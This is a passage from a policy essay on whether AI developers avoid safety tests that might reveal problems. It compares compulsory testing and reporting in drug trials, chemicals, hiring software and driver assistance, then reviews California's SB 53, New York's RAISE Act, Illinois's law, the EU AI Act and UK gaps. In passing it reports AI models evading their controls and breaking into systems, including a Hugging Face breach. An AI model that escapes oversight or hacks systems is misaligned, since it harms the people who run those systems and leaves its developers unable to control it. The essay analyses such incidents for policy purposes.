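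Before searching, the ordinary developer expects to lose 1.8 from what it might find, and the one known for safety expects to lose 3. A reputation for safety therefore makes a developer more honest about its findings but gives it more reason not to search. The effect on searching reverses if customers or recruits can see that the developer searched and reward it by more than the extra expected loss, or if the fault would probably be discovered anyway.

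Developers that market themselves on safety can therefore be expected to test most where outsiders would notice a missing test, and to publish bad results. Their gaps should be in searches that outsiders don't know are possible. Anthropic fits this fairly well, since it searched its old transcripts only after OpenAI's announcement had shown everyone what to ask about. OpenAI's search of its own records for accidental grading of the chain of thought fits less well, because no outsider knew of that error.

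### What testimony would have to show

To establish motive, a witness would have to name a measurement the company could have made, identify who refused or stopped it, and report that the reason given at the time concerned the consequences of a bad result. For example, a manager might have written an email rejecting a study of lonely users because a bad result would force the company to limit their time on the chatbot. Evidence that the company was running other studies of similar cost would help rule out a lack of money as the reason. The witness should also have heard the reason directly or have a document that records it.

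No public testimony about a leading AI developer's safety research yet meets this standard. Robinson and Coxon describe haste and recklessness without identifying a study that managers refused because they feared the result. Cunningham gives advocacy as a motive, but mainly for limits on publication. Balesni says OpenAI gave him a reason, but it concerns talking to outsiders. In the interviews on demographic data, interviewees report the motive without naming the companies or the tests. The Meta researcher's message about deleting survey answers for "policy/legal reasons" comes closer, though it concerns Instagram, and Meta's head of Instagram disputes it.

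The lack of such a document is only weak evidence of innocence. Casper and colleagues expect companies to suppress written records of danger unless rules require them, and a manager who follows a lawyer's advice may refuse a study in conversation rather than in writing. Former employees could still say which studies they proposed, who rejected the proposals and what reason they heard for it. Most public accounts so far are about the broader question of whether the company is careful enough.

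## What happened when testing and reporting were made compulsory elsewhere

A company's reason for avoiding a test matters less when the law requires the test. Governments have imposed such requirements on drug researchers, chemical manufacturers, employers and carmakers. Each requirement is a natural experiment, a change that researchers did not arrange but can use to compare what people knew with and without it. The comparisons are rough because other things changed at the same time.

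### Drug trials

Suppose a researcher measures 20 unrelated outcomes in a trial of a drug that does nothing. By the usual statistical standard, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant benefit by luck. If the researcher can choose the main outcome after seeing the data, a useless drug can look effective.

Registration removes that choice by requiring researchers to name the main outcome in a public registry beforehand. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov and required registration for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. Over the next decade, many leading medical journals also made advance registration a condition of publication.

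Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large heart trials from before and after this change. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded all of them, and each tested a drug or dietary supplement. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered, and only 2 (8%) reported such a benefit.

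Of those 25 registered trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported nearly half of the trials as successes, close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations. Later trials did not use tougher comparisons, since about 60% of trials in both periods tested the treatment against a placebo. Unpublished results are also an unlikely cause, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size.

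A change in what the trials measured explains little of the fall in the share reporting a benefit. The earlier trials more often measured things like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can change more easily than it can prevent deaths. By a count from the study's tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used such a measure, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. But even among trials whose main outcome was death or illness, the share reporting a benefit fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

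Better ordinary heart care is harder to rule out as an explanation, since it leaves less for a new treatment to add. All the trials in the sample switched to registration at about the same time, so the study can't separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design cannot show causation and that the result may not apply to industry-sponsored trials.

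Registration remedies selective disclosure by giving readers a record to check the published result against, though it doesn't oblige anyone to run a trial. AI developers rarely provide such a record, and Reed and colleagues found that all three reports they examined lacked one.

A second American rule has worked less well. Since 2007, the law has required the sponsors of many trials to post their results on the registry, generally within a year of finishing data collection for the main outcome. The exceptions include the earliest safety trials, and sponsors can ask for more time if regulators have not approved the product. In a 2020 article in *The Lancet*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. About 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA had not imposed any by then.

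Companies were more likely to report on time than universities, which usually have less to lose from a disappointing result. That pattern fits neglect and a lack of administrative staff better than concealment. A company with a drug to sell also has more reason than a university to stay on good terms with the FDA, because it deals with the agency constantly.

### Chemicals

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007 with the slogan "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency before selling it. The required information increases with the volume, from basic properties at one tonne to long-term toxicity studies at 1,000 tonnes. REACH made the company responsible for producing the evidence, whereas American regulators at the time had to find some evidence of danger before they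 could order tests.

Before REACH, Europe's data gaps resembled those in the United States. In 1999 the European Chemicals Bureau, the agency's predecessor, found a full basic set of public data for only 14% of high-volume chemicals and no data at all for 21%. By 2018, the last of the law's phased deadlines, companies had registered about 21,500 substances. That total is not directly comparable with the 1999 figures, because it counts the substances companies filed records for without measuring how complete those records were.

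In 2015, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reviewed registrations for the highest-volume chemicals and judged that more than half failed at least one requirement. The European agency's checks have also found important safety information missing from most of the registrations it examined, although it deliberately selects ones that look weak.

One reason is that a company can often fill a gap without running a test, by arguing that its substance will behave like a similar one that has already been studied. This method, called read-across, can be sound science, and REACH allows animal tests only as a last resort. Read-across is also cheaper than a new study and less likely to produce an unexpected result. The agency has rejected many read-across arguments because companies supported them poorly.

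Another reason is that the agency issues the registration number that permits sales once it has confirmed that a file is complete, and examines the quality of the contents only later, for a sample of files. The law originally required it to check 5% of files, and the EU later raised this to 20%. A company whose file is inadequate must supply more data, but it can usually keep selling the substance in the meantime.

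REACH also doesn't require registration for substances below one tonne a year or for polymers, the class that includes most plastics. But these exemptions depend on facts an inspector can check, such as how much a company sold.

### Hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

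The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.45 divided by 0.50, or 0.9. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city law sets no minimum ratio.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched for audit reports and notices to applicants published by 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

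The study cannot show that about 95% of employers broke the law, because Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. An employer whose software ranks applicants can say that its recruiters make up their own minds, conclude that the law doesn't apply, and publish nothing. An outsider cannot distinguish that employer from one that uses no such software or one that is ignoring the law.

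Of the 391 employers, 18 published audits. If the law covered 50 employers, including those 18, 36% complied, but if it covered 300, 6% did. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closer to the truth, so the researchers called the result "null compliance". This uncertainty also prevents unraveling, because applicants can't infer anything from a missing audit if they don't know whether the law required one.

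A larger search found more audits but did not solve this problem. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and had collected 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening. The city keeps no public collection of audits, and some employers or auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

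Most of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have withheld them or stopped using their tools. An employer has little to gain from publishing a low ratio, which a rejected applicant could cite in a lawsuit.

Missing data can also hide a problem. In the example above, suppose another 100 people applied without stating their sex, and the tool advanced 30 of them. The audit would leave them out and report a ratio of 0.9. If all 100 were women, the tool would have advanced 75 of 200 women, or 37.5%, and the true ratio would be 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues found that, once they allowed for applicants with missing data, many tools could fall below 0.8. Employers that chose not to ask applicants about race or sex would therefore get audits that are harder to fail.

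The city specified which statistics an audit must report, but its rules largely let the auditor decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. The employer hires the auditor, so it can look for a lenient one.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors re-examined 32 companies that the city had already reviewed and found 17 cases of possible non-compliance, compared with the city's one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

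The city had particular difficulty when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Those are the employers the city most needs to find. Complaints are a poor substitute for inspections because applicants often don't know that software has screened them. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the city agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

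### Driver assistance

Many new cars can steer and control their own speed while the driver watches the road, which is known as Level 2 automation. In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which requires carmakers to report serious crashes involving these systems. Carmakers must report a crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. Until 2025, they also had to report a Level 2 crash if a vehicle needed towing.

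Before the order, NHTSA's timely information about such crashes was limited and varied from one carmaker to another. By December 2025 carmakers had filed nearly 2,900 Level 2 reports. Tesla filed 2,439 of them, about 85%, while Ford filed 35 and nine carmakers each filed fewer than 10. These figures come from *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a summary of an investigation of two fatal crashes by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency.

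Tesla's lead in crash reports doesn't show that its cars are 70 times as dangerous as Ford's. Tesla's cars send data to the company over the mobile network, and 83% of its reports began with that data. Carmakers without such a system usually learn about a crash when a customer complains or files a claim. Carmakers also don't have to report how many of their cars are on the road or how far people drive them, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

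Suppose two carmakers each have 1,000 reportable crashes. The first learns about 800 of them from data its cars send, and the second hears about 50 from customers. The public record then shows 16 times as many crashes for the first. If the first halves its crashes to 500, it will report 400 and still look eight times as dangerous as the second. NHTSA warns readers about this distortion, but a newspaper or a customer comparing the totals may miss the warning.

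A carmaker can be slow to learn about fatal crashes involving its own cars. On February 24, 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise, the company's hands-free system, hit a stationary car in San Antonio and killed its driver. Ford found out nearly two weeks later from a post on an online forum. On March 3, another Ford using BlueCruise killed two people in Philadelphia, and Ford learned of that crash around a month later, when the NTSB contacted it.

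Both cars were sending data to Ford, but Ford had not designed its data programs to detect crashes, and the programs didn't transmit whether an airbag had gone off. The car in Philadelphia called the emergency services automatically, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was on.

A carmaker must report a crash only once it receives notice of it, so a carmaker that collects less information has less to report. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls this a significant weakness. The order can therefore discourage carmakers from collecting evidence, as a duty to disclose does in the economic models. But the NTSB did not find that Ford had limited its data to avoid reporting. Ford may have built the programs to study how people used its cars and never adapted them to the order.

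NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which summarises an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot system, found that even Tesla did not know about every Autopilot crash and had missed some severe ones. A car can send data only if it has a mobile signal and the crash hasn't damaged its antenna. Tesla also receives data mainly when a crash sets off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags go off in only 18% of police-recorded crashes. The gap in the reports is smaller than that percentage suggests, because the reporting order doesn't cover most minor crashes, but the order does cover a crash that puts someone in hospital without setting off an airbag.

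The reports were still useful. In the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes, 510 of which were reported under the order. For 109 of the others, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled every model with the system. Tesla's detailed records helped establish the fault, which might have taken much longer to find in a car that recorded less.

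NHTSA also checks whether reports arrive on time. Its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) asked Tesla why it had filed numerous reports months after the crashes and whether any reports were still outstanding. The request had to start from reports that Tesla had eventually filed, so this kind of check doesn't catch crashes that a carmaker never hears about.

Two proposals would reduce the advantage of knowing less about crashes. Consumer Reports wants carmakers to be required to find and report crashes if they can receive data from their cars. This would cover a company like Ford, which had a data connection but didn't use it to look for crashes. However, a carmaker could avoid the requirement by selling cars with no connection. The NTSB recommends that NHTSA require every new Level 2 car to have equipment that notifies its maker of a reportable crash, which would remove that option.

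A rule requiring AI developers to report the serious incidents they know about would have the same flaw as the crash order. A developer that monitors all its agents would report more incidents than one that monitors none, and would look less safe. To compare developers fairly, the public would also need to know how much each one monitors and how much people use its models.

### Which features went with more evidence

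The table compares the rules, with the two duties on drug trials listed separately because they differ in design.

| Rule | Who decides whether it applies | Who chooses the test or data | What a company or researcher loses by not complying | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | Law and journals | Researchers, before they see the results | Publication in many leading journals | Editors and any reader |
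| Trial results reporting | Law, by type of trial | Researchers | Possible fines, none imposed by 2020 | FDA, which rarely acted |
| REACH | Law, mainly by volume sold | Law, but companies can propose substitutes for tests | The right to sell | European agency, which checks every file for completeness and a sample for quality |
| Local Law 144 | In practice, the employer | City sets the statistics; the auditor decides much of the method | On paper, the right to use the tool | City, which missed most of the problems that the state found |
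| Crash reporting | Law, but only once the carmaker has notice | Carmaker, through what its cars record and send | Possible fines | NHTSA, which can audit reports |

REACH and trial registration, the rules that produced the fullest records, deny something valuable to anyone who doesn't comply. Local Law 144 does too in theory, because it bars employers from using unaudited tools, but nobody inspects a tool before an employer starts using it. An editor or a chemical buyer can ask for a registration number, while a job applicant may not know there is anything to ask about. Denying access therefore seems to work only when someone checks compliance first.

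Comparisons between whole rules provide only weak evidence, however, because the rules differ in too many ways. For example, toxicologists had standard tests long before REACH, whereas bias audits were new. Governments may also impose strict rules where they expect companies can meet them. With only four industries and at least four design features, several explanations fit the outcomes equally well. The outcomes are also hard to compare because a chemical file, a crash report and an audit don't contain equivalent amounts of evidence.

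Comparisons within a single rule are more informative, because more of the circumstances stay the same:

- City and state officials reviewed the same 32 companies under Local Law 144 and found 1 and 17 possible problems respectively, which suggests that the quality of checking matters a great deal.
- Tesla and Ford were subject to the same crash order, and the difference in their reports owes much to what their cars transmitted.
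- Under REACH, the same companies filed complete forms, which they needed in order to sell, but often filled them with weak data, which they could correct later.
- In the registered heart trials, 2 of 25 succeeded on the outcome their researchers had declared, while 12 succeeded on something else.

These comparisons also have weaknesses. The state's 17 cases were only potential violations, and Tesla and Ford differ in how many cars they sell and how people drive them. But each comparison suggests a specific way a company can comply with a rule without producing the evidence the rule was meant to obtain.

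The case for independent checking is the strongest, because poor checking left problems undiscovered in New York and weak data in European files. The case for an objective trigger, such as a company's sales volume, is also fairly good, because Local Law 144 and the crash order both lost evidence when the duty depended on what a company concluded or happened to know. The evidence that market access must depend on the test is weaker. REACH is the only one of these rules that enforced such a condition on companies, and it obtained many files without ensuring that they were good.

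## What AI laws and liability rules require companies to find out

The first laws on the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which legislators call frontier models, mostly require developers to write and follow their own safety plans. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's follow in January 2027. The European Union gained the power to enforce its rules in August 2026.

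A law reduces strategic ignorance only if it leads a company to collect evidence it doesn't already have, so the table separates the evidence each rule makes companies create from the evidence it makes them disclose.

| Rule | In force | Evidence companies must create | Evidence companies must disclose | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Tests that the company's own framework promises | The framework, summaries of risk assessments, critical incidents | The state said the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold |
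| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | As in California | As in California, but the framework must go into detail | Not yet in force |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit of compliance | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025; enforceable from August 2, 2026 | Evaluations and risk assessments of the most powerful models | Technical documents on request, serious incidents | First formal requests for information on August 24, 2026 |
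| EU code of practice | Published July 2025; voluntary | State-of-the-art evaluations of four named risks, and monitoring after release | A safety report on each model, sent to the regulator | The regulator uses it to judge whether signatories comply with the act |

### California's self-written duty to test

The strictest parts of SB 53 apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), each must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including testing for dangerous capabilities, using outside assessors and managing the risks of internal deployment. The developer must comply with its framework, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

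The act creates a duty to test, but the developer decides what it must test. If a developer promises in its framework to run a biological weapons evaluation before every release, skipping the evaluation breaks the law. But the act sets no minimum for the number, method or quality of tests, so a developer with a vague framework has less to comply with. A developer can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

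The reporting duties also depend on the developer's framework. At release, a large developer must summarise the risk assessments it conducted under that framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. If it made no assessment, it has nothing to summarise, though it may have broken a promise in its framework.

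The act also covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Increased loneliness among a million heavy chatbot users would not qualify, however strong the evidence. SB 53 does not address several gaps that audits have found, including long-term effects on users and evidence on model welfare.

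*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), presents SB 53 as a way of generating evidence. Lawmakers who act early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify what the companies say. One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives companies' reports, and an adviser to OpenAI.

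SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Officials review incident reports and can sue, but the act gives them no power to test a model or inspect a developer's records. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues partly agree, saying California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

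An early complaint shows how the law can work without inspectors. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says the company did not publish them. The group could spot the omission because OpenAI had promised the assessments. A developer that had promised less would have been harder to accuse, which gives developers a reason to promise less in the next versions of their frameworks.

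The $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue at the smallest company the strict rules cover. OpenAI's two-week training pause after the Hugging Face breach almost certainly cost it far more, so the fine alone would be a weak reason for a company to look for problems that might lead to such a pause.

### What New York and Illinois add

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 left out many of the earlier bill's stricter requirements, including safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits and penalties based on the cost of computing.

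New York's law copies most of California's wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets that office consider further reporting and publication requirements. The office could therefore ask for more detail about tests, but the act doesn't clearly let it order a developer to run one.

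A large developer also can't operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This rule resembles the registration requirement in the EU's chemicals law. But the New York statement covers ownership, addresses and contact details, so a developer can complete it without testing anything.

Illinois is the first state to require an independent yearly audit of large developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

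The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the auditor's pay depend on the result. These terms are stricter than those in New York City's law on hiring software.

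The Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has done what the law and the developer's own framework require. If the developer promises only one weak test in its framework and runs it, the auditor can report full compliance. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so it can still look for a lenient one. The audit should catch tests that the developer promised and skipped, and results that it left out of its reports, but it won't reveal tests that nobody thought to promise.

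### The European duty to evaluate models

The EU AI Act contains the clearest duty to test. A company that offers a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods and document the results. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful. The act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws.

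The code of practice requires signatories to assess four risks in every such model: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. They must try to bring out a model's full abilities, the step that developers' reports have described least completely. They must also monitor models after release and, with some exceptions, bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the act.

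Companies still have considerable discretion. A signatory must consider whether its model creates other systemic risks, such as risks to public health, but it makes the first judgement itself. A developer could decide that emotional dependence on its chatbot isn't a systemic risk and leave it unstudied. As with chemicals, the company also sends the regulator a report but doesn't need approval before it starts selling.

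The European Commission has more power than American regulators to challenge a developer's choices. It can evaluate a model itself if a company's documents are insufficient. It can also restrict access to a model and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters in September that a recall was possible "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

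The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins by their models because it judged the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews's reporting on these requests, reports that the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models.

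Legal experts dispute whether the act applies to those incidents. One likely difficulty is that it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. If the exclusion covers such models, Europe's duty to test would be weakest during internal deployment, which is also when outsiders know least about a model.

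Separate EU rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, have yet to take effect. They will require providers to examine their data for bias, and will allow them to process sensitive data, including data on race, when strictly necessary to detect bias. This permission would remove one reason companies give for not checking whether their software discriminates.

### Incidents that nobody detected

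These rules all require companies to report some incidents, but they differ on what a company must know before it has to report. In California, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, so the deadline doesn't start if the developer never discovers the incident. The American crash-reporting order for cars has the same weakness.

New York and Illinois set a shorter deadline and a lower threshold. The developer has 72 hours from learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A company can't postpone the deadline just by declining to draw the obvious conclusion. If staff trace a security alert to a model that has evaded its controls, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2026, the 72 hours could start even if they decide the matter isn't serious.

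The New York and Illinois wording probably doesn't cover evidence that nobody at the company has read. Anthropic, for example, had records of three break-ins for up to three months before examining them. Courts would have to decide whether a company has "learned" facts that exist only in its files, and the more natural reading is that somebody has to see them first.

But a developer can still break the American laws by violating its own framework, which must describe how the company identifies critical incidents. If it promises there to monitor its agents and then switches the monitor off, it has violated the framework whether or not it missed an incident. European rules come closer to requiring companies to search for incidents. The AI Act obliges companies to "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them, and the code of practice tells signatories to look for them, including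 in news reports and social media posts.

The definition of an incident limits what companies must report more than the deadlines do. California's definition covers some kinds of death and injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. State officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), so OpenAI had no duty to report it under SB 53. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

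### Employees who know what was not tested

An employee may be the only person who can tell the authorities that a company decided against a test. California bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and report to their directors every quarter. Illinois has similar rules. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees there depend on general state law.

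California's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer on a product team who discovers that colleagues have disabled a monitor may not be covered, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of the act.

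Whether SB 53 helps a safety researcher also depends on what they report. If a manager cancels an evaluation that the framework promised, the researcher can report a violation. If a manager rejects a study of lonely users because the result might be embarrassing, that refusal would be the clearest evidence of strategic ignorance, but SB 53 doesn't help the researcher because the study concerns no catastrophic risk and the framework never promised it.

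SB 53 also protects disclosures only if they are made to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Two of the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026 say the company objected to their contacts with outside safety organisations. Even if they are right, SB 53 itself doesn't protect conversations with such organisations.

### Ten gaps in British law

The United Kingdom has a government testing body, the AI Security Institute, but no law on frontier AI. Developers give the institute access voluntarily. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned members of Parliament in *Guardrails for growth* that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

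The committee named ten gaps. Five of them concern evidence:

- The government has no statutory power to gain access to models.
- Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
- Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release.
- Developers don't have to report incidents.
- Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The other five concern what happens once someone has the evidence. Britain has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable, and it has no power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also found weak controls on training and internal deployment, too few safeguards for irreversible releases, and inadequate ways for injured people to get compensation.

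Missing definitions and missing tests affect each other. If nobody has decided beforehand which result is unacceptable, a developer can run a test, get a worrying answer and call it tolerable. Setting a threshold in advance gives failure more serious consequences, so the developer has more reason to avoid the test unless the law requires it. The committee proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside targeted rules, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

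### The case against heavier duties

The US federal government wants fewer state rules on AI. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", so that companies don't face "50 discordant State ones" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes this opposition to a concern that overregulation will discourage AI development.

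People who hold this view make three main arguments. The first is that compliance is expensive. Every audit, filing and evaluation takes engineers and lawyers away from other work, which hurts a start-up more than a large company. Fifty sets of rules would multiply the expense even if each set were reasonable.

Another concern is that a mandatory test could soon measure the wrong thing, because developers release new versions every few weeks while a legislature may take years to revise a list of tests. Making developers wait for permission to release a model would also delay its benefits. John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that legislators should begin by requiring openness from developers, since detailed rules can't keep up with AI. Under this approach, companies would choose their own methods but have to explain them.

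American officials see AI as a race with China that has consequences for military and economic power. If American developers have to stop for tests that Chinese developers can skip, the most capable systems may eventually come from companies that American and European regulators have little control over. Heavier legal duties on American developers could then make the world less safe and the United States poorer.

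These arguments are stronger against some duties than others. The cost objection is weak against SB 53's main requirements because they exempt companies with revenue of $500 million or less. The patchwork objection is also weaker than it looks for frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the California, New York and Illinois laws substantially harmonised and a de facto national standard, although Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork.

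The arguments about speed and China are stronger against a rule that a regulator must approve every model before release. They have little force against a requirement to search stored records for break-ins, since Anthropic's search took two days. Opponents are also right that a prescribed test can become obsolete, but a company that chooses its own tests can leave out those that might produce unwelcome results. As a compromise, a regulator could choose the questions and update them often, while companies choose the methods and outsiders check those methods.

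### Willful blindness and failure to test

Lawsuits may give companies a reason to investigate where statutes don't require it. In the leading American case on willful blindness, a Hong Kong company called Pentalpha bought a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any American patents, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began selling its fryer.

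In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court treated Pentalpha as if it had known that it was causing infringement. Courts can treat a defendant this way only if it believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough.

A manager who ordered staff to delete survey answers because they seemed likely to reveal harm could meet both of the doctrine's requirements. A company that had never surveyed its users probably would not, because it may have suspected nothing, and it is unclear whether not doing a study counts as a deliberate action. The doctrine also matters only where a law requires knowledge, as American privacy law does for some duties towards users under 13.

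Most claims for injury don't require proof that the company knew of the danger. In negligence and product liability cases, a plaintiff can argue that the company should have tested. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case about an insulation worker who died after exposure to asbestos, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert. It said they had to keep up with scientific discoveries and test their own products.

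Other courts have been less willing to hold companies liable for failure to test alone. In *Valentine v. Baxter* (1999), a case about breast implants, a California appeals court rejected a separate duty to conduct long-term tests. A plaintiff who relies on such a duty has to show that the missing test would have revealed the danger in time to prevent the injury, but the result of a test that was never run is unknown. The decision matters for AI because many leading developers are in California and only a long study could establish the effects of heavy chatbot use.

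A company can't always excuse its failure to test by showing that its competitors don't test either. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. The court still held the owners responsible, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available device. A plaintiff could make the same argument against a developer that had no sycophancy test if a competitor had published one years earlier.

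### How the fear of disclosure affects what companies write

American courts let each side in a lawsuit demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Discovery has exposed much of what the public knows about tobacco companies and Meta, but it also gives employees a reason not to write things down. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident. Anyone who writes a memo about a similar incident now knows that state attorneys general may read it.

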